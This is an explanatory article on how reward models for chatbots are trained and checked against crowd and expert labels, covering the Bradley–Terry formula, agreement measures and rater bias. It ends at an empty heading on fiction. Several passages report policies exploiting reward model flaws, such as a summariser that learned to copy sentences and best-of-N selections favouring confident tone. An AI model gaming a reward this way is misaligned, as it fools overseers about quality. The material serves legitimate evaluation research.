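# Reward models measured against expert gold labels and against crowd raters

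## Reward models, their raters, and the labels used to check them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt (a question or instruction to a chatbot) and an answer, and returns a single number. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, so that the answer people would choose gets the higher number. They then use the number to train the chatbot or to pick the best of several answers it has written.

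The method exists because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary, but most people can say which of two replies is better. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a core intuition for why the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Developers often treat a reward model's score as a measure of quality. Researchers test this by comparing the model's picks with labels from other sources, such as votes by ordinary users, judgments by doctors or lawyers, or the results of a program that checks the answer. These labels do not always agree with one another.

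### Training on people's choices

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, a close predecessor of ChatGPT. The recipe remains a common reference point. OpenAI gathered prompts, most of them from customers trying out its earlier models, and had a language model (a program that generates text) write several answers to each. About 40 contractors then ranked the answers, four to nine at a time. Each ranking contains many preference pairs, where a pair is one prompt with two answers, one of them marked as preferred. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking is an efficient way to collect them. The rankings covered about 33,000 training prompts.

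These contractors had passed a screening test that measured how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups and how well they spotted harmful text. They weren't chosen for knowing medicine, law or programming, so they were crowd raters, meaning paid or volunteer raters selected without regard to their knowledge of the subject at hand. Crowd raters also include the people who vote on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer.

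The reward model itself starts as a copy of a language model. Engineers replace its last layer, which would normally predict the next word, with one that outputs a score. To turn two scores into a prediction about raters they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(a rater picks A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

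Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The formula gives 0.73, a prediction that about 73 raters in 100 would pick A. Training compares this prediction with a rater's choice and computes a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to that choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, which raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is larger when the prediction was worse. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still uses this objective.

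The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 0.73. Scores therefore have no natural zero, and a high score does not by itself mean that an answer is good. (Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero.) Similarly, Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a preference pair is often not correct, only better than the other one.

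In a well-fitted reward model, the gap between the two scores also reflects how lopsided the raters' vote would be. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the total penalty is lowest when the gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. Whether A is true affects the scores only to the extent that raters notice and let it influence their choice.

How much weight raters give to helpfulness depends partly on their instructions. OpenAI asked the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data. When they judged the finished models, it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model learned from the labels that put helpfulness first.

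Reward models are usually judged by pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the labelled winner higher. Random guessing would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the held-out group. So most of what the models learned was common to the contractors rather than specific to those in the training groups. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

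Training labels can come from language models as well as from human votes. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* describes preference data in general as noisy and often based on LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to compare or grade answers. The training procedure is the same in either case, but the score predicts the choices of whichever source supplied the labels.

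### What the score is used for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues lowered the score by a penalty that grew as the language model moved away from its starting point, because the reward model's scores become unreliable when the language model drifts too far.

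Best-of-N sampling requires no further training of the language model. A developer draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Training the language model on the selected answers is called rejection sampling, and Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 answers or more per prompt.

All of these methods search for high scores, so they find answers the reward model overrates as well as good ones. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) describe this problem for best-of-N in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Drawing more answers raises the chance that one is correct, but also the chance that one exploits a flaw in the reward model. If the reward model slightly overrates a confident tone, the winner among 32 answers may just be the most confident. On a set of programming problems, many of the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested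 did worse as the number of answers grew past a certain point.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to write summaries, using a reward model trained on 60,000 human comparisons. The language model became what they called a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the source text and skipping the irrelevant opening. The hired raters preferred its summaries to reference summaries written by people, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. They also warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate such a model with the same pool of raters whose choices trained it. Success would show that the model had fitted those raters, but not whether their choices reflected what anyone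 cared about.

### Labels that come from people

Heeding the warning requires a label from outside the training pool, and researchers have used five kinds. Any of them can serve as a gold label, which is a label that researchers treat as correct because of how it was produced. A gold label is only as reliable as the process that produced it, so researchers always need to name that process.

An invented example helps distinguish the five. A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 20 kg. The usual single dose is 15 mg per kilogram, or 300 mg for this child. Answer A is warm and well organised. It reassures the parent, explains how to measure the syrup, lists the symptoms that call for a doctor, and gives the dose as 600 mg. Answer B reads, in full, "300 mg, every four to six hours, no more than four doses in a day."

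Crowd preference is the choice that crowd raters make between two answers, usually pooled over many raters. It shows which answer most of these raters picked under the instructions they were given. Some of their errors are label noise, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button. These errors are random, so they tend to cancel out as votes accumulate. Other errors come from systematic rater bias, which pushes votes in the same direction, so collecting more votes only makes the wrong label look more certain.

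When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, they agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on positive-toned continuations of a text and 46% of the time on summaries. The researchers disagreed among themselves because many of the texts were close in quality and the task had no unambiguous right answer. Their lower agreement with the hired raters suggests that the raters applied a somewhat different standard, although less careful work could also explain it.

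As for bias, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment that varied the assertiveness of outputs. Human raters preferred the more assertive ones, and assertiveness also distorted their marking of errors. Their overall preference scores covered many kinds of error but under-represented factual mistakes and inconsistency. Most crowd raters would probably pick A on the paracetamol question, because few know the dose by heart, A looks more helpful, and nothing in its tone suggests a problem. The label would accurately record what people liked, which is what a developer wants for some purposes. Frick and colleagues treat the pooled votes of many users as an unbiased estimate of human preference, and there may be no better standard on matters of taste.

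Expert preference labels are made the same way as crowd preference labels, except that the rater has training in the subject. The expert reads both answers and picks one overall. The weakness is that the expert weighs length, layout and clarity together with correctness, and the label does not show which of them determined the choice.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons of chatbot answers made by more than 736 clinicians in 28 countries on a platform called MOOVE. The clinicians did not know which model had written each answer. They also rated the answers separately on criteria that included accuracy and harmlessness. Surface features (length and, where the platform had recorded them, clarity and completeness) explained slightly more of the variation in the clinicians' overall choices than the accuracy and harmlessness ratings did. Elhassan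 and colleagues call this result descriptive and make no causal claim. Clarity and completeness are also real merits in a medical answer, so a clinician who rewards them has not necessarily made a mistake. Still, the finding means that a clinician's overall choice cannot be read as a verdict on safety.

In the invented case, a paediatrician who reads closely will notice the 600 mg and pick B. One skimming her fortieth comparison of the evening may pick A because it lists warning signs and B doesn't. Someone who sees only the label can't tell whether she read closely or skimmed.

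An expert rating on a stated criterion separates qualities that a preference weighs together. The expert rates one answer on one question, such as whether it is factually accurate, using a fixed scale. MOOVE's scale runs from −2 to +2, and −1 or below marks a clinically meaningful failure. Here Answer A would get −2 for accuracy and B would get +2, but A would probably score higher than B on completeness. Each rating covers much less than a preference does, which makes it easier to interpret.

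Elhassan and colleagues had preferences and safety ratings from the same clinician, so they could count the comparisons in which the chosen answer had a lower safety rating than the rejected one. To build a safety-adjusted ranking of models, they reversed the recorded preference wherever the clinician had rated the losing answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness. This adjustment rests on the view that safety should outrank appeal in medicine, which the clinicians' votes could not have settled.

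A rating for accuracy doesn't measure whether an answer is useful, and two answers with the same score yield no winner. Experts also disagree, and Elhassan and colleagues point out that in clinical work the disagreement is not always error. Two doctors may make different assumptions about the patient or about how much risk is acceptable, and opinions often vary most on the cases that matter most for safety. A single expert's rating hides this disagreement, and averaging several experts' ratings can hide it too.

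### Labels that come from checks and from other models

Labels based on verified correctness don't depend on a rater's taste. A program runs the code against unit tests (small automatic checks that a function returns the expected output), or compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. Frick and colleagues built a set of such labels to use alongside their crowd votes. They took five existing benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following, drew 32 answers to each prompt from the same language model, and used each benchmark's own checking function to mark every answer right or wrong. To test reward models with these marks, they assumed that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

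Treating a correct final answer as the sign of a good response is reasonable for a sum, but less so when the response reaches the right figure by accident. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, partly to avoid rewarding a model that had guessed a multiple-choice letter after nonsensical reasoning. Lambert notes the same limit in reward models trained on final answers alone, because the labels don't record errors in the reasoning. Unit tests have a similar gap, since a function that fails on an empty list can pass every test if none of them includes one.

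The check can also reject a right answer. A program has to find the final answer in the text before comparing it with the correct one, and it may not recognise "one half" as 0.5. In *RewardBench 2*, a broad test for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found this step so unreliable that they inspected every mathematics item by hand.

For the paracetamol question, a script could look for a figure in milligrams and compare it with 300. A would fail and B would pass. But a third answer with a dose of 300 mg every hour would also pass, and it would be dangerous. An answer of "15 mg for each kilogram of body weight", which leaves the parent to do the multiplication, would fail although it is correct. The script checks only one number, and most questions people ask chatbots have no such number to check.

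LLM judges supply some of the labels used to check reward models because they can grade any text cheaply. For the factual questions in *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues asked two language models to judge each answer independently as accurate or inaccurate, kept the label only when both agreed, and then spot-checked examples. Such a label shows that two models agreed about an answer, so its value as evidence depends on how often both are wrong about the same answer.

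LLM judges make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to judges accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves. As a result, each judge in that study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and some judges favoured models from their own developer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine LLM judges on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

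A formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into a number of independent judges. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation c, the judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × c) independent ones. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which gives roughly 3.5.

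The same arithmetic applies to a pair of judges that are each wrong on 10% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of items. With a correlation of 0.21, both are wrong on about 3%, and with 0.39, about 4.5%. Requiring both to agree still removes most errors, but the remaining ones are mistakes that language models share. A reward model built from a language model may well make them too, in which case the labels are least reliable where an independent check would be most useful.

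Language models often disagree with experts when labelling specialist documents. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models the written guidelines that human experts had followed when labelling documents in finance, law and biomedicine. Four general-purpose models, answering directly, matched the experts' agreed labels on 64% to 69% of items on average. When three models discussed their labels, their accuracy improved and their agreement with one another became almost perfect, but they did not always settle on the right label when one of them had proposed it. One model rarely changed its first answer even when another had the correct one.

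Those were models from 2024 and early 2025, and today's would probably score higher. But greater skill does not seem to make judges' errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found that the dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different companies. They recommend first estimating the shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, which still requires people or checks to establish the correct labels.

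Two current LLM judges would very likely both catch a doubled dose of paracetamol and choose B, because the correct dose appears on many web pages. If the drug were rarer and its recommended dose had recently been lowered, two judges trained on the same older texts could agree on the outdated dose, and A would pass unflagged.

So the same pair of answers can get different labels. Crowd raters would probably choose A. The accuracy rating and the script favour B, and the paediatrician's overall preference depends on how she reads the answers. A split pair is a preference pair on which the crowd label and the gold label name different winners. On pairs where the labels agree, a reward model that learned only to spot fluent, complete-looking text could earn the same pairwise accuracy as one that learned to spot correct doses. Split pairs can show which label the reward model follows when the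 two disagree.

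## How agreement is measured, and what two scores show together

Researchers can score how well a reward model matches a set of labels in several ways, each of which leaves something out. Distinguishing a model that follows the crowd from one that follows the gold labels requires two scores on the same pairs, one against each set of labels.

### Scores against one set of labels

Pairwise accuracy, the simplest measure, counts every pair equally, whether 95 raters in 100 preferred the winner or only 51 did. A model that scores the winner 0.01 higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 3 points higher. Ties need a separate rule. Frick and colleagues, for example, drop every Arena vote in which the visitor declared a tie.

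Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much label error pairwise accuracy can miss. Wu trained reward models on a public set of human preferences after swapping winner and loser in a random share of the pairs. With 10% of the labels swapped, pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The margin, the average lead of the winner's score over the loser's, shrank much faster. It halved at about 16% swapped labels for the smaller of two models and about 33% for the larger.

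Some of that shrinkage is expected under the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose 73 raters in 100 prefer answer A, and someone then flips 30% of the labels at random. About 59 labels in 100 still favour A, so a well-fitted model still picks A, but A's best-fitting lead in score falls from 1.0 to 0.4. Pairwise accuracy doesn't reflect the smaller lead because it depends only on which answer the model picks.

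One-right-of-four accuracy is a harder test. For most of *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues give the reward model four answers, one of them correct, and count a success only when the correct one scores highest. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

Scores on this scale look lower than pairwise accuracy even when the model's ability is the same. Suppose a model ranks the correct answer above any given wrong one 80% of the time. If its comparisons with the three wrong answers were independent, it would succeed on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the items. They are not independent, because all three involve the same correct answer, so the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of the lead, and it allows for only one good answer per question.

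Malik and colleagues wrote a separate set of 102 prompts for questions with several good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, by more than the spread among the correct ones. If it gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.2 and "brown" 2.0, the order is right, but the gap between the two correct answers is 0.8 and the gap between "green" and the wrong answer is only 0.2. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to choose "red" over "green" more strongly than it learned to choose "green" over "brown".

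The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, suits labels that mark individual answers as right or wrong. For every cut-off score, the ROC curve plots the share of correct answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer outscores a randomly drawn wrong one, so random guessing gives 0.5. If the correct answers to a prompt score 0.9 and 0.6, and the wrong ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, a correct answer outscores a wrong one in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

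AUC averages over the whole ranking, so it can be high even when the top-ranked answer is wrong. Suppose a reward model ranks 32 answers, half of them correct. It puts one wrong answer first, then the 16 correct ones, then the other 15 wrong ones. Its AUC is 240/256, or 0.94, but best-of-32 sampling returns the wrong answer.

Pooling answers from different prompts is also difficult because reward scores have no natural zero, and one prompt's answers may all score higher than another's. Frick and colleagues therefore rescale the 32 scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1 before computing the AUC. This discards the original spread of each prompt's scores, so scores from 2.00 to 2.01 end up covering the same range as scores from −5 to 5.

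The best-of-N curve plots the average quality of the answer that the reward model picks against N, the number of answers it picks from. If a language model solves a mathematics problem 30% of the time, the curve starts at 0.30. A perfect reward model picks a correct answer whenever there is one, so its curve follows 1 − 0.7^N, which gives 0.76 for four answers and 0.94 for eight.

Frick and colleagues summarise the curve by its highest point, its value at 32 answers, and the average squared difference between the score of the picked answer and that of the best one available. If a reward model's curve climbs to 0.55 at eight answers and sinks to 0.45 at 32, reporting only the highest point would hide the decline. The curve also depends on which language model wrote the answers, so they repeated the measurement with four.

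The quality marks have to come from outside the reward model being tested. Wu ran best-of-N sampling with each of the reward models trained on swapped labels. The score each model gave its selected answer rose as N grew, even for a model trained with half its labels swapped, which had nothing to learn from. Wu then rescored the selected answers with the model trained on the original labels, and the half-swapped model's selections scored no better than random picks. Wu calls the rescoring model "gold", but it is also a reward model trained on human preferences, so the experiment does not show whether any of the selected answers were correct.

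### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who choose at random will still agree on half of all two-way choices. Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two raters agree on 73 of 100 pairs and each picks the first answer half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.46.

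For a given rate of agreement, kappa depends on how lopsided the choices are. Jha (2026) reports in *Whose Gold?* that the labels in MultiPref, a public preference dataset from 2024, favour the second answer by 1.78 to 1. Two raters who each lean that way would agree 54% of the time by chance, so the same 73% agreement would give a kappa of 0.41. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two raters choose each option at the same rate as each other, kappa equals the share of choices one rater would have to copy from the other, choosing independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement.

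*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied the same formula to whether two decision-makers are right or wrong on the same items. The paper compares people with image-recognition programs, but the method works for any judge with a gold label. It addresses the problem that raw agreement between accurate judges mostly reflects their accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two judges who are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors still agree on 90.5% of items.

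Klein and colleagues show that kappa used this way cannot be high when one judge is much more accurate than the other, and that it is exactly zero when one judge makes no errors and the other makes some. A reward model that always matched the gold label would therefore get a kappa of zero with the crowd, even if the crowd were right 99% of the time. Kappa is also imprecise on small samples. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items.

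Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each pair of answers, it takes the share of rater pairings that agree, then averages these shares and corrects for chance. Suppose three raters judge four pairs, and the first answer in each pair gets 3, 2, 1 and 0 votes respectively. All three raters agree on the first and last pairs, but only one of the three rater pairings agrees on each of the other two. The average agreement is 0.67. Chance agreement is 0.50 because half of all the votes went to the first answer, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.33.

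Fleiss' kappa does not show who disagreed with whom. Suppose two crowd raters and two experts judge a pair of responses, A and B, and the vote is two against two. Both crowd raters may have chosen A and both experts B, or each group may have been divided. Fleiss' kappa treats these cases the same, although only the first suggests that the crowd and the experts apply different standards.

### Two scores on the same pairs

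Now suppose that a study has a crowd label and a gold label for every pair, and that each label names one winner. Four shares describe the results:

- a is the model's agreement with the crowd.
- g is the model's agreement with the gold label.
- q is the crowd's agreement with the gold label.
- s is the share of split pairs on which the model sides with the gold label.

Where the crowd and the gold label agree, the model matches both or neither, so those pairs add the same amount to a and to g. Any difference between the scores must come from the split pairs, which make up a share 1 − q of the total. With only two answers to choose from, the model sides with the gold label on a share s of them and with the crowd on the other 1 − s. So

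g − a = s(1 − q) − (1 − s)(1 − q) = (2s − 1)(1 − q)

The model scores higher against gold labels than against crowd labels if it agrees with gold on more than half of the pairs where the two labels differ. If it agrees with gold on exactly half of those pairs, the two scores are equal. This holds however the gold labels were produced, because the derivation doesn't assume they are correct.

*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives another form of the same relation, for a classifier compared with other classifiers (the reference) instead of a crowd. The classifier's accuracy minus its agreement with the reference equals the reference's error rate minus twice the rate at which the two are wrong together. In the paper's example of four items, the classifier and the reference are each wrong on two items and wrong together on one, so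 accuracy and agreement are both 50%.

The share of split pairs on which the model sides with the gold label is s = 1/2 + (g − a) / (2(1 − q)), where a is the model's agreement with the crowd, g is its agreement with gold, and q is the crowd's agreement with gold. Suppose a model matches the crowd on 75% of pairs and the gold label on 70%, and the crowd matches gold on 90%. Split pairs are only 10% of the data, so the model's two scores could differ by at most ten points, and here they differ by five. In this case s is 0.25, so the model followed the crowd on three split pairs out of four.

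If a study reports only a and q, g can still vary widely. The model departs from the crowd on a share 1 − a of the pairs, and the gold label does so on a share 1 − q. With two answers, the model and the gold label agree whenever both depart from the crowd or neither does. They agree most when their departures overlap as much as possible, and least when the departures overlap as little as possible. This gives

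|a + q − 1| ≤ g ≤ 1 − |a − q|

Geirhos and colleagues derive the same limits for two observers whose accuracies are known. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derive upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate when its errors are related to those of the person who labelled the test.

When a and q are both 0.8, g can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0. If the model is equally likely to disagree with the crowd whether the crowd is right or wrong, g is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. The table shows how four models would score on 100 pairs when the crowd is right on 80 of them.

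| Reward model | Correct on the 80 pairs where the labels agree | Sides with gold on the 20 split pairs | Matches the crowd | Matches gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the gold answer | 80 | 20 | 80% | 100% |
| Copies the crowd | 80 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Departs from the crowd on 20 pairs at random | 64 | 4 | 80% | 68% |
| Departs from the crowd on 20 pairs, all of them pairs where the crowd is right | 60 | 0 | 80% | 60% |

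A test against crowd labels alone would rank the copying model first and could not distinguish the other three, although one of those is perfect and another is wrong on 40% of the pairs. The first two models behave identically on the 80 agreed pairs, so adding more pairs of that kind would never distinguish them, but the 20 split pairs do.

### Noisy labels and biased labels

A model that always picks the right answer scores 80% against crowd labels that are wrong on 20% of pairs. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that no classifier can score higher than the share of labels that are correct, if the errors depend only on the true label and each true label is recorded correctly more often than it is recorded as any other label.

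Label noise also compresses the differences between imperfect models. If the crowd's errors fall on pairs regardless of whether the model is right, then

a = gq + (1 − g)(1 − q)

When q is 0.8, the formula becomes a = 0.2 + 0.6g. A model that improves from 70% to 80% on gold would improve only from 62% to 68% on the crowd's labels. When q is known, inverting the formula gives an estimate of g, but this takes more data than testing on correct labels. For a model that is right 80% of the time, about four of these noisy test labels give as precise an estimate as one correct label. Lam and Stork derive such ratios and remark that the number of noisy labels needed can be "surprisingly low".

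For a = q = 0.8, the formula gives a gold score of 100%, while the earlier calculation gave 68%. The earlier calculation assumed that the model's disagreements with the crowd were unrelated to the crowd's errors, and the formula assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the crowd's errors. A researcher with only crowd labels cannot check either assumption.

The agreement rate between raters is a poor estimate of the cap on a model's agreement with a single rater. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions, the second from InstructGPT. If all pairs were equally difficult, 73% agreement would mean that each rater picked the majority's choice 84% of the time, since 0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16 is about 0.73. If raters were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, that rate would be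 73%. A model that always picked the majority's choice would therefore match a single rater on somewhere between 73% and 84% of pairs. It could agree with people more often than they agree with one another without being better than their pooled judgment.

Noise in the training labels does less harm than noise in the test labels. If each training label is right 80% of the time and the errors are random, the model that best fits the labels gives the right answer a probability of 0.8. Because that is above one half, the model picks the right answer every time. With enough data, it therefore becomes more accurate than its training labels. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives conditions under which a classifier trained on faulty labels still approaches the best possible accuracy, measured against correct labels, even when the chance of a wrong label varies from item to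 item.

*Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that labels from email users had higher error rates than the best spam filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source.

Reward models also tolerate random label errors well. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public preference datasets, and the models trained on them kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved toward one half, so the models became less certain but mostly did not reverse their picks. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with average accuracy on the original RewardBench falling from 84% with clean training labels to 76% with half of them replaced by random ones and 53% with all of them replaced.

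Systematic rater bias does not average out in this way. Suppose that on 80 of 100 pairs, each rater picks the right answer 90% of the time. On the other 20, the wrong answer is longer and sounds more confident, and 70% of raters choose it. A model that fits the votes perfectly gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7 on those 20 pairs, so it gets them wrong. Overall, it is right on 80% of pairs, the same accuracy as the majority label.

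On new votes from the same raters, the fitted model, which has learned their bias, would match a random rater's vote 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86% of the time. A model that always picks the right answer would match it only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time, so a developer choosing between them by held-out accuracy would keep the worse model.

A reward model might still be more accurate than the biased labels it was trained on if, for example, the language model it started from already represents the facts well and there is too little training data to override them. But the training objective doesn't encourage this, so a developer can't count on it.

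Real errors may be neither fully random nor all in one direction. In a further experiment, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the clearest winners or the closest calls. In the smaller model, swapping the clear pairs reversed 23% of the preferences and swapping the close ones reversed 40%. Swapping half of all labels at random, which removes all the information, reversed 44%. Both targeted versions had the same number of wrong labels, so a developer can't tell from the error rate alone how much harm the errors will do. Wu also found that with half the labels swapped at random, the scores tended to follow the length of the answer, so a reward model with no usable signal can still end up with a systematic preference.

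### Datasets with both labels

Computing s requires both labels on the same pairs, and few benchmarks provide them. Malik and colleagues compare nine sets of reward-model tests and classify each as measuring either correctness or agreement with a preference. Frick and colleagues' benchmark accounts for two of the nine because its two parts use different prompts. One part has 16,038 votes from Arena, and the other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. One reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched the crowd on 66.6% of the Arena pairs and picked the correct answer on 69% of the checkable ones. These two figures aren't enough to compute s, because some of the difference between them may come from the difficulty of the questions, and there are no crowd votes on the checkable answers from which to estimate q.

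MultiPref is the main public exception. It keeps four separate judgments for each of its 10,461 pairs, two from ordinary crowd raters and two from experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as having a graduate degree in the relevant field, and counts 227 raters in all. Raters also recorded separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The gold label is an expert preference, so even a perfect s would show only that a model follows the experts' choices, not that those choices are correct.

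About 26% of MultiPref's judgments are ties, which a study must drop before applying the identity above. *ResponseRank* tests its models on MultiPref's official labels, which combine the judgments by majority vote, so its accuracy figures don't show agreement with experts and crowd raters separately. Each group has only two raters, so there is no majority when they disagree. Jha avoided the need for a tie-breaking rule by keeping only the 2,885 pairs on which both crowd raters agreed and both experts agreed. These pairs are probably easier than average, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them.

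The other datasets that Jha examined are less useful for comparing expert and crowd ratings. PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and a varied group of participants, assigned one participant to each conversation, so no two people rated the same item. HelpSteer2, which Nvidia released for training reward models, has averaged scores for each answer but does not identify the raters or include direct comparisons, so nobody can separate one group's judgments from another's. Human judgments from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, include 292 items rated by two groups, but those groups are the benchmark's authors and recruited experts, not crowd raters.

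Even MultiPref has only about 265 split pairs, based on Jha's 9.2% disagreement rate, which is enough to estimate s to within about six percentage points. A new study of 300 pairs with the same disagreement rate would have about 28 split pairs and a margin of error of nearly 19 points, too wide to distinguish a model that usually follows the crowd from one that follows neither side. Researchers could get more from the same budget by asking crowd raters to vote on pairs that already have a verified answer, then collecting extra pairs of the kinds on which the two labels tend to disagree.

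## How crowd and expert raters differ on the same answers

An expert and a crowd rater may prefer different answers because the expert spots an error that the crowd rater misses, or because they want different things from an answer. They may also differ for reasons unrelated to expertise, as any two people do on some pairs of answers. Few studies have both kinds of rater judge the same material, and the results depend a good deal on the material and on who counts as an expert.

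### Factual errors in a confident tone

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them and people wrote the rest. One group of crowd raters gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. These included factual mistakes, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, and inconsistency (misstating something in the request).

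A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual mistakes and inconsistency lowered it much less. Four types of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect, but each appeared in under 1% of the texts, so the regression had very few examples of them.

The small weight on factual mistakes could mean that crowd raters don't mind them much, or that they don't notice them. The regression can't separate the two, because crowd raters also marked the errors. If they missed most of the mistakes, many texts marked as accurate contained some, which would shrink the estimated penalty.

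The crowd raters seemed to find facts hard to judge. They agreed with one another least on factual mistakes. They also marked texts as less factual when the researchers had deliberately paired the texts with the wrong prompts, although the prompt doesn't affect whether a statement is true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of a text, which then affects everything else they mark.

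A second experiment measured how many mistakes the crowd missed. The researchers had language models write 1,500 texts under hidden instructions. Some instructions asked for a cautious, uncertain tone, some for an authoritative and persuasive one, and others for very simple or very complex language. Crowd raters marked the errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Leaving out the texts that refused to answer, the two groups found factual mistakes at these rates:

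| Hidden instruction | Crowd raters | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Confident tone | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd rated the cautious texts the least accurate of the five kinds, while the authors rated them the most accurate. In confident texts, the crowd marked errors at about an eleventh of the authors' rate. The cautious texts may have contained fewer mistakes partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. That would also explain how a preference for detailed, assured answers can lead to less accurate ones.

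The authors' figures come from small samples. The 300 examples cover five instructions, or about 60 each, so 24.6% is roughly 14 texts and 12.5% is roughly six. The difference between the crowd's and the authors' ratings is far too large to be due to chance on confident texts, but could be due to chance on cautious ones.

The "experts" in this experiment were the authors, who had designed it and expected a confident tone to mislead people. They weren't specialists in the subjects of the texts. The experiment compared crowd raters doing a paid task with researchers checking carefully, so it doesn't show what professional knowledge adds. It does suggest that more time and care could fix many of the crowd's errors on everyday facts, without hiring specialists.

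Instructions also affect raters' scores. When raters had to look for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected those errors more closely than the scores of raters who judged only overall quality.

### Fiction, judged by writers and by general readers

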